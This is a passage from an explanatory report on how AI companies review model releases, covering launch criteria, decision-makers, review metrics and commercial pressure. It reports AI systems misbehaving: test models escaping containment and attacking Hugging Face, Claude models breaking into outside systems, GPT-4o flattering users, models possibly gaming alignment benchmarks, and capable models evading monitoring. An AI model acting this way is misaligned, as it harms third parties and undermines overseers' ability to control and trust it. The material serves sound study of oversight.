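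Choosing the measure after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Suppose an unsafe product has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one of five independent tests. If the team can pick whichever result looks best, the product has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least one. Adding cases until the result is good enough also makes it easier for an unsafe product to pass, so the team should fix the size of the test in advance too. It can choose a larger test at that stage. Two misses in 2,000 cases, for example, would give an upper limit of about 0.36 per cent on the miss rate.

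Judging models against a baseline can also let risk build up over successive releases. Ziosi and colleagues describe developers who judge a new model by the risk it adds to some baseline, which may be their own last model or a rival's. If each release may be 10 per cent riskier than the one before, eight releases in a row can pass and the last can still be more than twice as risky as the model the company started with.

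A good criterion leaves room for error. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover weak testing, later improvements in a model's abilities, and safeguards that people get round. For those reasons, the companion's team might set its pass mark at 0.25 per cent, even though it could tolerate 0.5.

Some risks have no measurable target before launch, and users' dependence on the companion may be one of them if the company can't wait for a three-month trial. The team can still commit in advance to a stopping rule. It could admit 5,000 users, ask them each month how often they see friends, and stop admitting new ones if the average falls by more than a fifth. Without a comparison group, a fall might only reflect the onset of winter. But it would be better to pause for a false alarm than to argue about what the figures mean after 200,000 people have subscribed.

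Sometimes a team has a good reason to change a criterion after seeing results. For example, the clinicians might discover that 50 of the test conversations contain no real hint. The team should keep the old criterion and its result on file, write down what was wrong, and get the change approved by someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. It should then retest the companion on conversations that nobody has used to improve it.

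## Deciding whether to release

A launch criterion has no effect unless somebody enforces it. The companion chatbot failed its criterion, with a possible miss rate of 0.56 per cent against a limit of 0.5 per cent. Someone at the company should now tell the sales staff that the launch is delayed until the app passes a test on new conversations. Whether anyone does so depends on who sees the result, who makes the decision and who can reverse it.

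### Who decides at five companies

Large developers describe these arrangements in their safety frameworks and annual reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also named its decision-makers in the version that applied until the company rewrote it in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) lists the later changes in a public log.

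| Company | Who reviews | What they see | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Assessment teams, plus a Sensitive Uses team for high-impact products | Test results and mitigations | Not named in its account of release reviews | An executive council and a board committee oversee the whole programme |
| Google | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum for models; central experts and product forums for applications | Risk evaluations and safety guardrails | The Launch Review forum, for models | Not named in its account of the forums |
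| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields as needed | Risk assessment, test results and residual risk | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees compliance |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse a decision |
| Anthropic | Staff, plus outside reviewers in some cases | Risk Reports covering all deployed models | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer until February 2026; not named in the log since | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review |

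OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from several departments. Its members read a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. They may recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards are too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may reject the advice. OpenAI says its leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership chooses the group's chair, who settles disagreements among members, and appoints the members for one-year terms, so a chief executive could ignore unwelcome advice and replace the people who gave it within a year.

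OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. But the committee does not have to approve a release beforehand, and a reversal may come too late to prevent harm. Employees provide a weaker check. Any of them may request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details, so an executive who overruled the group could not easily hide that from colleagues.

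OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, has a firmer rule, under which OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds mitigations that reduce the risk enough. Staff must also record why they consider the risk acceptable and what could undermine that judgement. But the same leaders still decide, so the rule restrains them only if the company has defined "acceptable" before they see the results.

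A good release decision also depends on the people who prepare the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies disbanding it. Neither side disputes that separate leaders now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture. Having one person oversee all the leaders partly answers this objection, but she may still miss a danger that arises only when abilities combine. In an example from OpenAI's own framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also act alone for long periods might get past the monitoring that the company uses to track every other risk.

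One part of Meta's framework allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to approve a frontier model, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, and neither version clearly lets the Director stop a release that the Chief AI Officer wants. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. Reports will go to an internal governance team and to the same two officers, who may themselves be the subject of a report.

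Google gives less detail and does not say who sits on the Launch Review forum or what happens when members disagree. A separate council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board advises on the long-term risks of highly capable AI, but Google does not describe it as approving individual launches.

Under the policy that applied at Anthropic until February 2026, staff wrote a report on each new model with recommendations about deployment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then made the final decision. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, and the choice of reviewers needs the trust's approval. These powers give the trust better evidence but don't let it block a launch.

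### How Microsoft sorts its launches

Most releases are not frontier models, and no executive could study every one. At Microsoft, employees therefore answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software assigns the requirements that fit its level of risk. Factual questions are sensible because an engineer eager to launch may sincerely believe that her product is low-risk, but she is less likely to misjudge whether it remembers users' conversations.

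The software can still sort a product wrongly if the form omits an important question, or if the product changes after the team fills it in. Microsoft has added quality checks but gives no error rate for the sorting. At 2,500 releases a year, wrongly assigning even 2 per cent to a lighter review would leave 50 products without the scrutiny they needed.

A product goes to the Sensitive Uses team if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

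- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare could
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a safety alert system in a factory could if it failed to warn a worker
- restrict or undermine human rights, as computer vision in a public square could if it discouraged people from assembling there

The companion app would qualify for the review because it could cause psychological injury. Its makers could not avoid the review by saying that the app is no substitute for a therapist, because they can foresee that some people will use it as one.

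Microsoft seems to read the criteria broadly. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings from a user's work account, qualified because it can act for the user, which none of the three criteria mentions. More than 30 per cent of recent Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomy. Nearly 30 per cent were systems that Microsoft built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences.

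### What the review figures leave out

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews, or about ten per working day, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews. The Sensitive Uses team has handled just over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter arrived in that year. The rise could reflect more products, broader criteria or staff more willing to submit their work.

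Even the meaning of the larger number is uncertain, because Microsoft variously describes the 2,500 as reviews it conducted, releases it assessed and cases that employees submitted for guidance. A team that submits a case may later abandon the product, and receiving guidance does not mean the team has permission to release it.

Microsoft's account of its release reviews does not state how many launches the reviewers refused, delayed or changed. Without those figures, the number of reviews does not show how often they affected a release. A company that reviewed 450 products and approved them all as submitted could report the same total as one that required changes to 150, postponed 20 and refused five.

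Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork has the same gap. The agent asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request. It also refuses to evaluate an individual employee's performance. These are good limits, but Microsoft does not explain whether the reviewers insisted on them or the product team had always planned them. Microsoft also reports that tests found "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks and other failures, but gives no figure or baseline.

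A count of refusals would help, but it would be hard to interpret on its own. A company with no refusals may have timid reviewers, or its product teams may fix problems early because they know the reviewers are strict. To tell these apart, the company could record each product's design and planned launch date when the team submits it, then compare them with the final design and actual launch date. It could also give 50 approved cases to a second panel that doesn't know the outcome. If the second panel wanted major changes to 15 of them, the original reviewers would need to explain why they had approved those cases.

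OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, and Meta promises a report with each frontier release. Readers can check the reasoning in these documents, but the companies would not normally publish one for a model that reviewers stopped.

### Automated risk review at Meta

In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its product risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously assessed new features on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy and society. Under the plan, a product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, along with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new kinds of risk, but no longer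 by default.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex ones. There is a reasonable case for this, since people who review many trivial changes may stop reading them carefully, while software applies the same rule each time. But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He warned that self-assessments of this kind had sometimes turned into box-ticking.

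The risk depends on which cases the software decides without human review, so the 90 per cent figure alone is not enough to judge it. Suppose Meta makes 10,000 changes a year and 100 of them carry a serious risk. If the software picked 90 per cent of cases at random to decide itself, about 90 of the serious ones would never reach a human reviewer. If it correctly passed 95 of the 100 to people, only five would go unreviewed, and the reviewers would have more time for each case they saw. Meta would need people to recheck a random sample of the automated decisions to learn which scenario is closer to the truth.

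Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automation replaced some of the manual work. Meta's April 2026 framework describes a mandatory company-wide risk review that checks, before each new launch, that teams have put the mitigations in place. An internal governance team periodically examines how the company manages risk. The framework does not state how many reviews involve a person, so the mandatory review could be either the older, more manual system or the automated one.

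### Advice or veto

There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's arrangement, in which experts advise and an executive decides. Delaying a release can also hurt people, for example by keeping a useful health tool from patients. Reviewers who can block a launch may become too cautious, because others will blame them for a visible accident but rarely for benefits lost to a delay. A single decision-maker can weigh the harms of releasing against the harms of waiting, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible.

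But the executive is also responsible for revenue, and advice is easiest to dismiss when following it would be expensive. Favorable numbers can also outweigh advice, as when OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 although some expert testers had felt that something was off. A veto forces the executive to persuade the reviewers, but it works only if the executive can't replace them. A company may also respond to a strong veto by appointing reviewers who will never use it.

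Whether reviewers can veto a launch should probably depend on whether the company can undo the harm. If engineers can switch a feature off within an hour, it may be enough to let an executive overrule the reviewers in writing. A veto is safer for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download. As a middle option, a company could let the reviewers' objection delay a launch until the board has read it. The companion app's clinicians could have this power over the crisis filter without any say over the app's price or design.

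### Reviewers inside or outside the product team

Reviewers on a product team know the product and can object before engineers have built the risky part, but they share the team's deadline and often its manager. Central reviewers are more independent and may recognise a flaw they have seen in another product, but they usually know less about this one and depend on the team's description of it. Microsoft uses both, with "responsible AI champions" in its product groups and a central office that works with them on sensitive cases. The combination makes sense as long as the team's reviewer can go to the central office without the product manager's permission.

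Some companies have gone further and brought in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their staff assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on site. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. They can see far more than outsiders who have only the finished product, but they may grow close to the staff they assess, so rules on conflicts and cooling-off make sense. At Anthropic, the trust can reject outside reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick lenient ones.

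### One gate or several

A company can hold one large review just before launch or several smaller ones along the way. Smaller reviews let it stop a bad idea before spending much on it, and each limited release provides evidence for the next decision. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. Meta requires a preliminary assessment before trying out a model on a limited share of users if the model is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than those it tried or released before.

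Adding gates does not always make a release safer, because reviewers may relax if they expect someone else to catch a problem later. Suppose one careful reviewer would stop 50 per cent of unsafe products. Three such reviewers, working independently, would let through only 12.5 per cent. But if each of the three relaxed and stopped only 20 per cent, about 51 per cent would get through, slightly more than with one careful reviewer. A company can reduce this danger by assigning a different question to each gate. For the companion app, reviewers might ask at the design stage whether it should exist, before the trial whether the crisis filter works, and before the full launch whether trial users saw less of their friends.

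### Review before internal use or only before public release

For a long time, it seemed natural to review a model just before its public release. A company's own staff are few, trained and easy to contact, and they have to use a model to test it. A full review before every internal experiment would also slow down research, including safety research.

This argument has weakened as models have learned to act on their own. Constantin recounts that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A review before public release could not have prevented this, because the models caused the harm during testing.

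OpenAI's 2025 framework already applied to more than public releases. It covers agents that only staff use if they are a substantial advance in capability, and it requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale internal use of systems with high cyber capability. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to internal use but objects that the company does not specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is reasonable, because a team could comply with the requirement by using weak safeguards.

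The rule for the Critical level became relevant in September 2026, when OpenAI rated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level (*Path to Astra*). Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed an even earlier check. Developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

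An early review can be less demanding than the final one. Before an experiment, reviewers mainly need to know what the model can access, who is monitoring it and how to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, roughly follows this pattern, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal use and wider protections against misuse after release.

The companion's maker faces a smaller version of the same choice when it considers letting 40 employees try the app for a month before the formal review. Some of them may be lonely or depressed, and their most private conversations would be stored on their employer's servers. The launch criterion can wait until after the trial, but the crisis filter and a strict limit on who can read the logs need to be in place before it starts.

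## Judging whether a review caught the right risks

Suppose the companion chatbot passes its test and launches, and six months later nobody has reported a death. The company still can't tell whether the review worked, because it can't count harms that didn't happen. The review may have prevented several deaths, or it may have made no difference because no user needed the crisis filter. Some users may also have died without anyone connecting their deaths to the app.

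The direct way to measure a review's effect would be to release the same model with and without the review and compare the harm. No company does this, and it would be indefensible for an app that lonely people rely on. Comparing companies is less reliable because a company that reviews its products carefully probably also monitors them carefully, so it may record more incidents than a careless rival. Comparing one company's products before and after it tightened its reviews doesn't work well either, because the models and users change in the meantime.

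For minor features, a company could run an experiment in which every release gets the ordinary review and a random half also get a fuller one. But serious problems are rare, so the experiment would need many releases. If 2 per cent of releases cause a serious problem after the ordinary review, and the fuller review halves that rate, the company would need about 2,300 releases in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even Microsoft, which does nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews a year, would need almost two years.

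### What a company can count

A company can still measure parts of its review. Suppose the companion's list had 42 risks on it at launch, and the team looks back after six months:

| Measure | Companion | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later incidents that were on the list | 15 of 20 kinds of incident | 75% | Vague entries match almost anything |
| Listed risks with a tested mitigation | 21 of 42 risks | 50% | A mitigation can stop working after the test |
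| Problems found before launch | 40 of 50 problems | 80% | Poor monitoring after launch raises the figure |

The most direct check on whether the team foresaw the right risks is the share of later incidents that were already on its risk list. Someone who didn't write the list should match incidents to entries, using the version from launch day. Vague entries inflate the share, because many incidents will seem to match an entry that just reads "mental health". A very long list can also inflate it, even if nobody could act on 500 entries, so the company should also check what share of the listed risks have a tested mitigation.

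That second figure goes out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, describes a gap in Anthropic's filters for known chemical and biological dangers. The company took eleven months to notice it. Anthropic had listed the risk and built a safeguard, so a simple count would have marked the risk as covered throughout. Dating each test would at least show which safeguards nobody has checked recently.

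If a company judges a review by comparing the problems found before and after launch, it can improve the score by no longer reading complaints. Scores are comparable only between products that the company has monitored in the same way for the same length of time. Severity matters too, since ten problems that surfaced after launch may be worse than 40 that the team caught before it.

### Estimating what everybody missed

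All of these measures depend on problems that somebody eventually noticed. But two teams working separately can estimate how many risks they both missed from how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose the companion's 42 risks came from two teams. One found 30, the other found 24, and 12 were on both lists. The second team therefore found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40 per cent. If it was equally good at finding every other risk, its 24 are 40 per cent of the total, which makes 60:

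total = (first team's risks × second team's risks) ÷ risks in common = (30 × 24) ÷ 12 = 60

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different risks, so about 18 are missing. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so the teams may have missed almost none or as many as 33. The estimate depends on who decides whether two entries describe the same risk. If a more generous judge found 15 matches instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 48 and the number missed to nine.

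The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike. Suppose there are 100 risks. Forty would occur to most people in a technology company, and the other 60 only to someone who has lived through a mental health crisis or cared for a person in one. If both teams are made up of engineers, they will find risks only among the first 40. The second team's 24 risks are 60 per cent of those 40, so it finds about 18 of the first team's 30. The formula then estimates a total of 40 risks. The teams have found 36 between them and believe they have missed four, when they have missed 64.

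A large overlap may therefore mean that both teams were thorough or that they have the same blind spots, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. But it can be too high if the teams divide up the work. If clinicians list only clinical risks, security engineers list only technical ones, and just three entries match, the formula gives 240. The teams should have different backgrounds, but each should consider the whole product. Two language models would make a poor pair because they tend to give the same answers.

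The method can be applied to the experiment on software flaws in *Beyond Automation*. People with a language model found 104 problems and people without one found 62, with 46 in common. The formula puts the total at about 140. The two groups found 120 between them, so about 20 were missed. The real number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one group to find tends to be hard for the other.

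Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It had overlooked a set of transcripts, in which staff found a fourth case in August 2026 while preparing material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

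The earlier searches found four cases and the later one found the same four, which by the formula implies that none are missing. That is reassuring, particularly because the second search was broad. But four is a small number, and Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, so it could have missed any kind of misbehaviour that it tends to overlook.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update that made GPT-4o too flattering is a useful case because OpenAI published a detailed account of its own review. According to that account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

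The cause lay in training, where OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company then put the update through its usual checks. Standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like the update. Some experts who talked to the model thought it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts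 against the good test results and decided to launch the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had foreseen this risk. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on the model. But the launch process had no test for sycophancy, and better brainstorming would not have fixed that. The risk would therefore have counted as listed but not as covered.

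The A/B test was misleading because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. A model that has learned to please people will do well on a test of whether people are pleased, whatever the quality of its advice.

Whether the company should have listened to its testers, given what it knew at the time, depends on how often they are right. Suppose testers had doubts about ten of 50 updates, and four of those ten went wrong, compared with one of the other 40. A doubt would then raise the chance of trouble from 2.5 per cent to 40 per cent, which would easily justify a delay. If they had doubts about nearly every update, a doubt would be a much weaker reason to delay. OpenAI gives no record of which updates its testers doubted and how those updates turned out, but any company could start keeping one with very little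 effort.

A week after the launch, OpenAI said its decision had been wrong. It planned to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases offer updates first to volunteers willing to give feedback. It would also treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B test results looked good. This last change is the most valuable because an expert's unease may be the first sign of a problem that nobody has a test for, and a sycophancy test will catch only a repeat of the same failure.

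A promise to change a review process is weak evidence that the new one works. OpenAI could test the new one by including the withdrawn version of GPT-4o in a later review, without telling the reviewers, and seeing whether they reject it.

In this case, monitoring caught within two or three days what the review had missed, but it would have taken much longer to catch a harm such as dependence.

### The Grok image scandal

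In early 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports of "mass generation" of child sexual abuse material and of users "nudifying" people, including minors.

This harm was foreseeable. A few months earlier, Microsoft had named nudity and child safety among the main risks of its own image model. A red teamer could have checked for the problem in an afternoon with photographs of consenting adults.

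Whether xAI foresaw the risk is harder to establish. Its reviewers may have left it off their list, overlooking something that a competitor checked first. They may have listed it and launched with weak safeguards or none. Or the safeguards may have passed their tests before users found a way around them. The reported scale of the abuse makes it less likely that users relied on a rare trick, although tricks can spread quickly.

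The second explanation seems the most plausible, because the danger was so well known that experienced staff discussing an image generator would probably have mentioned nudity. Only xAI's dated risk list, test results and launch record could confirm this. If nobody thought of the risk, xAI needs different people in its reviews and a search of past incidents. If people did think of it, a longer list of risks would not help, and xAI needs better filters and someone with the authority to hold back a launch until they work.

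### Scoring the documents

Since companies' own accounts are partial, several outside groups assess them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, studied the published frameworks of twelve companies. They drew 65 criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers initially scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "may consider". Two more checked the scores for consistency.

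Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

The lowest marks concern whether reviews catch the right risks. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to find kinds of risk it hadn't already named, and none reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Collman and colleagues likewise complain that safety frameworks hardly allow for undetected dangers.

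These scores measure what companies write in their safety frameworks. Microsoft got 7 per cent for identifying risks, tied for the lowest in the study, although it publishes one of the most detailed guides to finding harms in products. The guide didn't count because it isn't part of the company's safety framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could set a threshold far too high and still get credit for having one.

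The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24 per cent. SaferAI's involvement suggests that the scale partly measures how closely a framework follows SaferAI's own ideas about risk management, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

xAI's framework scored 22 per cent for identifying risks, among the better results, and 5 per cent for treating them, the worst of the twelve. A company would get scores like these if it named dangers without committing to do much about them. The framework covers catastrophic risks, so the scores are not evidence of how xAI reviewed the image generator involved in the Grok scandal.

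### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas in its Summer 2026 index. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company publications, news reports, benchmark results and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

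The top grade was a C+, for Anthropic, with 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Three companies failed: xAI, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. (The institute's table gives OpenAI a C and its text a C+. The boundary is 2.3, so the C is right.)

Companies' practices are better evidence of whether a review could have caught a problem than any promise in a framework. The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testers finished. The reviewers also criticised leading companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

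But the institute can't verify what companies tell it, and a company that keeps quiet gets a poor grade whether or not its reviews are careful. The overall grade also includes indicators that don't measure how well a company reviews risks, such as whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

The grades for current harms come closest to measuring results because they draw on reported incidents as well as benchmarks. But the institute says this evidence probably understates the harm, since dependence, psychosis and suicide are hard to attribute to a product or compare between companies.

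Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest in both the index and the SaferAI study, but the two results are not fully independent. Although the institute's own experts graded the safety frameworks, they used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Both groups would therefore tend to miss whatever SaferAI's criteria leave out.

### Checking a company's own estimate of the risk

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, has tried to answer the harder question of whether a company's conclusion about actual risk is correct. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers, among other dangers, the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Its argument is a chain of claims, including that "threat modeling is sufficient".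 That claim is false if Anthropic has overlooked an important route to disaster, however good the evidence for the other claims.

In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's argument that this risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

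This was a judgement about actual risk, but Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report, which Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the researchers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

A company can reach the right conclusion with poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, which covers the danger that a model could carry out research and development in some field without people. Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low, relying partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably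 have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anyone who judged Anthropic's review only by whether its conclusion held up would have missed these flaws.

Outsiders can also find what the developer missed. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it found minor misbehaviour by the model that the company's assessment hadn't caught.

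Part of the difficulty is that nobody agrees on how to measure these dangers. Cotra (2026), a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to score well on them, much as it taught GPT-4o to get thumbs-up ratings. Cotra worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before the companies make claims precise enough to audit.

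Reviewers can judge risks better when they have more access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also used this data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold is meant to alert the company before the risk becomes serious, so not noticing that models had crossed it would be a significant failure even if no harm followed.

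Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that assessment. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warns that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's, although METR doesn't sell models.

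## How commercial pressure reaches a risk review

A company's own reviewers, unlike METR's, depend on its sales for their salaries. Managers rarely need to give an order to influence them, because commercial pressure usually reaches a review through deadlines, targets and budgets that managers set for other reasons.

### From the sales plan to the review

Commercial pressure reaches a risk review most directly through the launch date. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics workers at technology companies. Many found product teams friendly until ethics advice threatened to delay a launch. Senior managers set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and teams often asked for a review only at the end, after they had trained the model. Suppose the companion's reviewers find that its crisis filter fails in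 Spanish and needs six weeks of repairs. If they find this in October, the company can adjust its schedule for a March launch. A week before the launch, a delay would waste advertising the company has already paid for, and somebody will suggest launching on time and fixing the filter later.

A rival's release can lead a developer to move its own launch date forward. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that such "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Rivalry also weakens a reviewer's case against launching, because a manager can reply that holding back protects nobody if another company will sell the same thing next week.

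Engagement targets work more slowly. When a company judges a product by how much people use it, a safeguard that interrupts them looks like a fault. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, a former intern at a company that depended on engagement, had the job of proving that the company would lose more money without a safeguard than with it. He never saw anyone manage this. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a court in August 2026 that the company had put profits before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Meta rejects the claims. Béjar was talking about social media, but the companion's maker has a similar incentive, since a user who talks to it every night is likely to renew her subscription.

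Employees' career incentives also favor releasing products. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025), one product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". A manager who prevents an accident by delaying a launch for a month can show only the delay at her next appraisal, because the accident never happened.

Reviewers may also depend on the people they review. Some ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study had to ask product teams to pay for safety work out of the project's budget. It is harder for reviewers to press an objection if the product head decides their next assignment, or if they work under the executive who wants the release, as Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk does.

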